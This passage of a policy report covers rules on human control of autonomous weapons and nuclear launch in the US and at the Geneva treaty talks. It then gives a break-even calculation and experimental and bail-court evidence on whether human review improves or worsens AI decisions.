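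In April, the US military revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how American forces decide what to attack. It did not disclose the changes publicly, and Bloomberg revealed them in June. The revised document describes current practice as human in the loop, meaning that a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

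These passages are forecasts and don't authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions that use AI, but doesn't supply them. But planners and weapons designers use doctrine to decide what to prepare for. If they build forces around machines that act first, a later rule requiring human approval will be more expensive to adopt.

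In June, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Just Security pointed out in July that there was no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", which would complicate any new version. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the best public guide to its policy.

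The Pentagon has moved faster to reorganise the military's drone programmes. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring them under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes instructions from 30 November for the command to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The milestones Vincent lists include creating career fields for robotics specialists and choosing a commander, but no new rule on who must approve an attack.

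Congress could settle part of the question by statute. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual law on military policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It also refers to "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces that phrase to a provision from Senator Mark Kelly.

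The draft is more specific than the directive. Each weapon would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene in or stop an attack, have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and give controllers enough data to monitor the weapon. The military would record the data and logic behind target selection and keep a central store of information on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The senior reviews would become a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish them by itself.

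If Congress enacted these terms, the law would encourage weapons with a human on the loop, but it would not require that person to approve each attack. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The record-keeping might matter more than the phrase about responsibility, because investigators who had the target-selection data could at least ask what the operator saw and how long they took to respond. Virginia's legislators gave up a similar record when they weakened their bill on AI in criminal cases. Someone would still have to check the weapons, but the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

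The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate failed to open debate on its version on 14 July and had not returned to it by mid-November, while committee staff negotiated a compromise. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that on 2 December the talks were in their final stage and party leaders were considering attaching the bill to a government funding bill.

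If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The Senate's text on human judgment might still be reintroduced. It largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee when his party takes control of the Senate.

### Nuclear launch

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 declares it policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

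These are statements of policy. The Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This prohibition would be a human-in-the-loop requirement in the strict sense. Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

Nuclear launch is an easier case for such a rule than air defence. A mistaken launch could kill millions, which outweighs almost any benefit of a faster decision, and a country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait. But the human making the final decision may still depend on machines for all their information. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and if AI has identified the attack and proposed the targets, the president could end up approving its conclusions. The committee's draft doesn't prohibit AI in nuclear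 targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban in a separate bill.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a new rule. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements that a set of rules could contain, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

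Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

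The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". The experts can now draft a text and recommend whether it should be binding, but no state has promised to accept a binding one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

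Campaigners had wanted much more. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published shortly before the conference, three campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding prohibitions and controls. One of the three, Stop Killer Robots, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that humans can't meaningfully control. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

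Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed limiting the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, and the situations in which forces may use it. It also wants humans to be able to supervise the weapon and step in. These rules would not require a human to approve every shot, so an air-defence gun that shoots down missiles automatically could satisfy them. The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people would change more, because soldiers could no longer send out a machine to select human targets by itself, even with a supervisor watching.

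Many states and campaigners call for "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. It is usually a stronger requirement than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because control suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does. But a general could claim meaningful control over a weapon after limiting where and for how long it can operate, so a treaty that used the phrase without defining it would leave much of the present disagreement unresolved.

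Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejected weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The lifecycle includes design and testing, so the policy doesn't necessarily require a human to approve the attack itself. In past rounds of the Geneva talks, British diplomats argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and opposed a new binding treaty.

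China has supported a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features to be banned, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a way to stop the weapon. Very few armies would want the weapons that were still banned, since a weapon that nobody can stop also endangers its owner.

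Because the talks require consensus, some observers and former military officials have suggested moving them elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto. Governments took a similar route with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which they negotiated outside the UN framework after talks under the conventional weapons treaty had produced only partial limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could set a clear standard for human control, but it might not bind the countries that build most of the weapons.

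## How to test whether a human check helps or harms

Most of the rules on courts and drone strikes assume that a human will improve a machine's decisions. Whether that's true depends on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors the human corrects, and how often the human changes a right answer. With estimates of all three, we can calculate whether requiring review would reduce errors. Experiments suggest that it often wouldn't, although most of the detailed ones tested doctors, students or paid volunteers.

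### The break-even ratio

Let e be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong. Let c be the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer spoils by replacing them with wrong ones. After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer made:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Without review, the share of errors would have been e. So review reduces errors only if the errors it removes, ec, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − e)s. That is the same as requiring that

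c/s > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which is how many times more likely a reviewer must be to correct a wrong output than to spoil a right one. The ratio is 4 if the machine is wrong in 20% of cases, 19 if it is wrong in 5%, and 99 if it is wrong in 1%. It rises as the machine improves because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil.

In an invented example, software decides 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors and changes 3% of its correct outputs to wrong ones. The reviewer is therefore about 13 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to change a correct one.

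| Machine's error rate | Break-even ratio | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

The same reviewer reduces errors only while the machine's error rate is above about 7%. Below that, review adds more errors than it corrects. If a legislature requires review because today's software is poor, the requirement may therefore start to do harm as the software improves, even if the judges are as good as ever.

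A reviewer who picks cases to override at random has equal c and s, at least when there are two possible answers. That reviewer helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. A reviewer who never overrides the machine has no effect on errors, because c and s are both zero, but the review still takes time.

A reviewer has to be reluctant to interfere when the machine is very good, but even a ratio of 99 is achievable. Suppose a clerk intervenes only when the software has made a glaring mistake, such as reading the file of another person with the same name. The clerk might correct just 10% of errors but spoil only 0.05% of correct outputs, a ratio of 200. If the machine is wrong in 1% of 1,000 cases, the clerk would correct one error and add about half an error on average. That gain is tiny, but the reviewer in the table, who intervenes more often, more than triples the errors.

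When a decision has only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 80 of 104 overrides are right when the machine is wrong in 20% of cases, but only 20 of 48.5 are right when it is wrong in 5%. A court could use this check without estimating e, c or s if it could find out which overrides were right, but for bail it can do so only for defendants who were released.

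When a question has more than two possible answers, noticing an error is easier than correcting it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with suggestions from an AI model. When the model had low confidence, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion got the right answer only 28.9% of the time. A judge could likewise see that a recommended sentence is wrong and then choose another wrong one, whereas an officer with a veto only has to see that the strike is wrong.

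### Unequal costs and delay

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which is rarely reasonable for strikes. A veto over proposed strikes can stop a wrongful strike or lose a lawful one. If a wrongful strike is k times as bad as a lost lawful one, the veto does more good than harm when

kec > (1 − e)s

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrong and that the reviewer from the invented example can veto them. The reviewer stops 20 of the 50 wrongful strikes and blocks 28.5 of the 950 lawful ones. The veto therefore causes more errors than it prevents, but it still does good if k exceeds 28.5 divided by 20, or about 1.43. Most people would agree that killing a family by mistake is more than 1.43 times as bad as missing a chance to destroy an ammunition store. If only 1% of the proposals were wrong, k would have to exceed about 7.4, which many people would still accept. A mediocre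 reviewer can therefore be worth having for planned strikes, even with a fairly good machine. The argument is weaker when blocking a lawful strike also leads to deaths, for instance because the enemy rocket crew escapes and fires again.

When one kind of error does more harm than the other, this doesn't favour a judge's power to override in the same way, because a judge can create the more harmful kind as well as prevent it. Imagine bail software that is wrong in 20% of 1,000 cases. The same reviewer, now a judge, corrects 80 errors and adds 24. Suppose all 80 corrections detain people the software would wrongly have released, and all 24 new errors are wrongful detentions. If a wrongful detention is five times as bad as a wrongful release, the judge removes 80 units of harm and adds 120, which makes the outcome worse even though there are fewer errors.

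Delay can reverse the result for strikes. Suppose that an air-defence battery identifies 1,000 targets as incoming missiles, but 50 are airliners, and that shooting at an airliner is ten times as bad as letting a missile through. An operator with the usual c and s, who must approve each shot, saves 20 airliners, which is as good as stopping 200 missiles, and wrongly refuses to fire at 28.5 missiles. So far the operator does more good than harm. But if 20% of the other missiles get through while the battery waits for approval, that adds about 184, for a total of about 213 missiles let through, which outweighs the 200 gained. Airliners don't escape during the wait, because they fly slowly and stay within range.

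A battery that fires unless the operator objects would let fewer missiles through because of delay, but the operator would have only seconds to recognise an airliner, so c would probably fall. Delay also matters in courts if a defendant whom the software would release has to stay in a cell until a judge reaches the file, but a few hours' delay rarely decides the result.

These sums assume a fixed number of cases, but faster machines may increase that number. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where mistakes are costly, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Software that proposes targets faster could likewise lead to more wrongful strikes even if each proposal is more reliable.

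### The conditions that decide the result

For real reviewers, unlike the invented one, c and s vary. Most arguments about human review are about conditions that change one of the terms.

| Condition | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Lowers c |
| Overload | Lowers c |
| Thin information | Lowers c |
| Distrust of the machine | Raises s |
| Prejudice | Raises s |
| Fatigue | Raises s |
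| Loss of skill | Lowers c and raises s |
| Knowledge the machine lacks | Raises c |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Raise e, which lowers the break-even ratio |
| Enemy deception | Raises e, which lowers the break-even ratio |

Researchers have tested automation bias and distrust many times. This report bases its entries on fatigue, loss of skill and enemy deception on reasoning about how people and machines work, and a particular court or army might get different results.

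### Why reviewers miss errors

Doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan showed automation bias even after learning about it. In the trial, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had each received 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

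The doctors given planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Half their cases contained planted errors, so this second gap would be about 29 points in those cases if both groups did equally well on the rest. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

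The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations made participants much less accurate than they were unaided.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the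 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those percentages are close to what the test needs. The inexperienced radiologists had a c of about 20%. Their s was also about 20%, because they gave the wrong rating that often when the suggestion was right. At those rates they would make about 15 errors on the last 40 mammograms, while a clerk who accepted every suggestion would make 12. The very experienced radiologists would make between 11 and 12, so they would barely improve on software that was wrong 30% of the time. A hospital would probably not buy such bad software, and with better software the radiologists would have a harder ratio to beat.

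A trial in lung pathology found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists did worse by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in just 120 observations, so 12 of 120, or 10%, is the better measure of how easily it misled people. That is still far below what the mammogram study would suggest, so strong automation bias isn't inevitable.

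Reviewers also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This matters for the officer in Villar's example, who sees a finished target profile without the data behind it, and for a judge who receives a score from a secret formula. If the software leaves out the fact that would expose its error, even an alert reviewer may have no way to find the error.

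Overload has a similar effect. An officer who receives ten proposed targets in an eight-hour shift can spend 48 minutes on each, but one who receives 300 can spend only about a minute and a half. A machine's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

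A reviewer's c may also fall because the machine gets better. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, such as an occasional faulty item among thousands of good ones. If the invented reviewer's c dropped from 40% to 20% as the machine's error rate fell from 20% to 5%, review would raise errors from 50 to 68.5, compared with 58.5 if c stayed at 40%. The paper also cites a theoretical analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which found that keeping supervisors vigilant costs an employer more as AI becomes more accurate.

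Even a reviewer who knows where the error is may fail to fix it, and the failed attempt still takes up staff time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in American food-aid payments. In its main version, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and staff correct 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% of the detectable errors get fixed. Cutting either rate to 60% reduces that share to 48%. With either cut, only 17 jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors if staff checked just the flagged cases. Adding ordinary human review would raise that to 24 or 25, since people can find errors that the AI didn't flag.

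### Why reviewers spoil right answers

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies on why people reject algorithms that outperform them. In the first, 361 participants, most in their early twenties, played business school admissions officers. They had to predict how well real past students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. Some first saw a statistical model's 15 forecasts alongside the true results. Others made forecasts themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

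Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, an article on forensic science, reports that the effect appeared even in a task where the humans made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. Judges and officers who work with an algorithm every day will eventually see it fail, and they may remember one notorious failure better than its many routine successes.

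These participants had to choose the model or themselves for every forecast, so the studies don't measure s. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring it in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. In their experiment, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals, and some could change the model's predictions as much as they liked. That group's average error was 100 bicycles, against about 80 for the model alone, so their changes made the predictions worse on average. But 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions.

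The same experiment gives a reason to allow some human adjustment anyway. Only 51.1% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles. The second group also had a lower average error, 110 compared with 128, because more of them used the model. If people are free to ignore a machine, letting them change its output within limits may do less damage than not letting them change it at all. That argument doesn't apply where the law makes the machine's output binding.

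People can make a machine's output worse even when they don't distrust it. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes research in which forecasters saw patterns in random variation, were too optimistic, or made small changes to make a forecast feel like their own. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public failed to follow an algorithm's correct advice 45.1% of the time and West Point cadets 44.4% of the time, but some of them may just have been confident in their first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations and others dismissed alerts. In some studies, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was still performing as expected.

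A reviewer's average results can be acceptable even if prejudice makes review harmful for one group. Suppose the invented reviewer is a judge who spoils 11% of correct outputs for a minority that makes up a fifth of defendants, and 1% for everyone else. The overall s is still 3%. If the software is wrong in 20% of cases for both groups and the judge corrects 40% of its errors in each, review reduces errors overall. For the minority, though, c/s is about 3.6, below the break-even ratio of 4, so review adds errors. Whoever runs the test should therefore run it separately for each group that the reviewer might treat differently. The software may also make more errors for some groups than others, which is one reason people want a judge to review it.

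A tired judge may raise s by falling back on a habitual sentence instead of considering whether the software's recommendation fits the case, or lower c by signing everything. Loss of skill is likely to do both at once. Someone who has approved drafts for five years without writing a judgment may overlook errors and make worse decisions when departing from the draft. A trial in the first year would not show this, because the reviewers would still have the skills they learned before the software arrived.

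### Where the human has the advantage

Human review works best when people have information that the machine lacks. Staff who answered calls about possible child abuse used a program that sometimes displayed miscalculated risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The staff probably noticed the danger from the call or from other records. A judge might know that a bus strike explains why a defendant missed court, and an officer might have just heard that a family has moved into the target building. Such knowledge raises c without giving the reviewer any more reason to change right answers.

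Unfamiliar conditions make the machine less reliable. If a new drug or a new law raises the error rate of a court's software from 5% to 20%, the hypothetical reviewer goes from adding 8.5 errors per 1,000 cases to removing 56. People may not notice the change at first, so keeping the reviewer in place all the time can protect against it. With these numbers, doing so would reduce total errors if the software faced unfamiliar conditions more than about 13% of the time.

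A human check insures against unfamiliar cases only if people handle them better than the machine does. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues that used examples that differed from those the AI had learned from. On three difficult tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. If an enemy paints decoys to fool the software, the machine is wrong more often, which lowers the ratio the reviewer has to beat. But an officer who sees only the same camera feed may fall for the same decoys, so c could drop too. The officer is most useful with a separate source of information, such as a scout near the target.

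### What experiments have found overall

These conditions have opposing effects, so it helps to look at many experiments together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

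People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23. The first comparison is relevant to whether a court should give its judges software, while the second is closer to whether it should make judges review software that could decide without them.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. They illustrate this with experiments in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds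 were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI's 27% error rate gives a break-even ratio of 2.7 for both tasks, and participants exceeded that ratio only when identifying birds.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most bail decisions and strike approvals. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text, though that gain could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average, which weakens the case for laws that rely on transparency to make oversight work.

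These were mostly older systems, and laboratory tasks may not resemble real work. The results also varied widely between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* notes that the overall loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. Vaccaro and colleagues add that average accuracy can be the wrong measure for bail or radiology, where a human who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate overall. The calculation with k leads to the same conclusion.

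An update suggests that the problem persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outliers excluded. The evidence for this shortfall is much thinner, because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone.

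The AI agents could have missed or misread studies, and the human checks on their work were small. The analysis also doesn't measure how people's skills change over time. It found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain that. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes one such division, in which the machine decides alone when it is confident and otherwise gives a human a shortlist. This made decisions more accurate on some tasks. With this division, e is the error rate among the cases the human sees, which should be higher than the machine's overall rate.

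*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised medical trials from 2024 to 2026 that show a similar pattern. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. In the other two, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI didn't clearly beat AI alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply the break-even test directly. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with their sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so combining human judgment with AI seems to have worked well.

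In the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues report, the AI was wrong 92 times and the physicians' final answers were wrong 128 times. The physicians answered correctly in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, so c was about 34%. They answered incorrectly in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so s was about 10%. The ratio of c to s is 3.2, below the 7 needed to break even at that error rate. The physicians did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. However, these were exam-style questions, and a physician who can examine the patient would have information that the AI lacks.

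The sources also changed how the physicians treated the AI's advice. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched in 34% of cases if no source seemed to support the AI, and in 76.9% if at least one did. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, apparent support for the AI cut the share who kept their answer from 92% to 34.8%. Deference therefore lowers both s and c, so making an AI more convincing won't necessarily improve review.

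A court could run the same kind of study on closed cases, and an air force on recorded exercises. For each case, the researchers would need the human's first answer, the machine's answer, the human's final answer, and a reliable way to establish the correct answer. Without the machine's answer, they could show only whether the software helps the human, not whether the human improves on the software. Reviewers should not know how many errors to expect, because a judge who knows that a third of the drafts are wrong will read them more carefully than one who has a hundred real drafts to sign in a morning.

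## What the evidence from courts shows

To compare its judges with a risk score, a court needs to know which decisions were right. In bail cases, it can learn this only for the defendants it released, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judges' decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

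Researchers have partly worked around the problem, with mixed results. In one American city, most judges who overrode a bail score made less accurate predictions than the score did. In a Wisconsin trial, judges made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than would have resulted from following the score alone.

### What detained defendants would have done

Detained defendants could be more dangerous than released defendants with the same score. A judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, so it may be wrong to assume that the two groups would have behaved alike. Making no assumption leaves a range too wide to be useful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, calculated the results if every detained defendant would have behaved, and then if every one would have misbehaved. They found that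 the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Random assignment of cases to judges narrows the range. In many courts, a case goes to whichever judge is on duty, so over time the judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Because the outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are known, a researcher can have an algorithm pick 20 of them to detain and compare the remaining 70 with the 70 the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 missed court, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. This comparison doesn't need outcomes for the people the lenient judge detained, but it also can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges detain.

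*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) started much of this work with bail cases from New York City. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on information the judges had at the hearing. In their simulations, it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York judges are supposed to predict (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). An earlier version of the 2018 paper reported similar results in national data and found that judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative.

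Those gains came from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision. The judges in the data didn't have the algorithm, so the study can't show whether judges who saw its recommendations would do better than the algorithm alone. The judges' mistakes may also be less widespread than the gains suggest. In a later paper on New York, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. The true share could be higher, but the estimate is also consistent with many judges predicting reasonably well.

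### Judges who override a bail score

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who had risk scores, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each defendant got a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. The software recommended detention only for people who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges could override the software, and they did so for 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

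The researchers compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate, so a lenient judge didn't look inaccurate just for being lenient. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how the 80% with the lowest scores would have behaved if released. Some of those defendants had been jailed, so the researchers couldn't observe their behavior on release and used differences between judges to estimate it. Among defendants below a given score, they plotted the share each judge released against the share of those released who misbehaved, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Several judges already released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line didn't have to extend far.

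Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the score at the same release rates. Because the comparison holds the number of releases fixed, each extra release of someone who misbehaves means one more detention of someone who would have behaved. On average, the judges fell short of the break-even ratio. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and that 95% did worse than a more advanced algorithm of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used.

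They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This figure is much less precise, and the true share could plausibly be as low as 41%. About 15.9% of released defendants misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released, which would mean that the judges had detained the safer people. But the second figure has a margin of error of about two points either way, which is too wide to conclude that releasing everyone would lower the rate. The 2.4-point gap between the judges and the score is more reliable, with a margin of about one point.

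The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the score. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who were similar on the factors it included. They seem to have made better use of information that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. This change had no detectable effect on misconduct.

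Letting only the good judges override the score would require identifying them, which is difficult. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so the differences between them aren't just luck. But the estimates for most individual judges are too noisy to rely on. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict skill. The only characteristic that did was previous work in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but excluding them would still leave many weak judges free to override the score.

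Public pressure doesn't seem to help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### When the measured outcome is itself biased

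Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime because police miss many offences, sometimes arrest innocent people, and patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for similar conduct, a score trained on arrests will overstate the risk that Black defendants pose, as a critic told Government Technology. The test of the score has the same bias because it also counts arrests, so a judge who discounts an inflated score could be right about the defendant and still be counted as wrong.

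Angelova and colleagues partly answer this objection by repeating their analysis with only missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol. The results were similar. Missed dates are also an imperfect measure, since a defendant without a car or paid leave may miss court without trying to flee. But judges are supposed to predict missed dates too, so the objection doesn't account for most of their errors.

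A score can also be equally accurate for two racial groups and still produce different errors for each. Suppose that half of the people it labels high-risk and a tenth of those it labels low-risk are rearrested, whatever their race. It labels 40 of 100 people high-risk in one group and 20 of 100 in the other.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 40 | 20 |
| Never rearrested | 74 | 82 |
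| Labelled high-risk but never rearrested | 20 | 10 |
| Share of the never rearrested who got the high-risk label | 27% | 12% |

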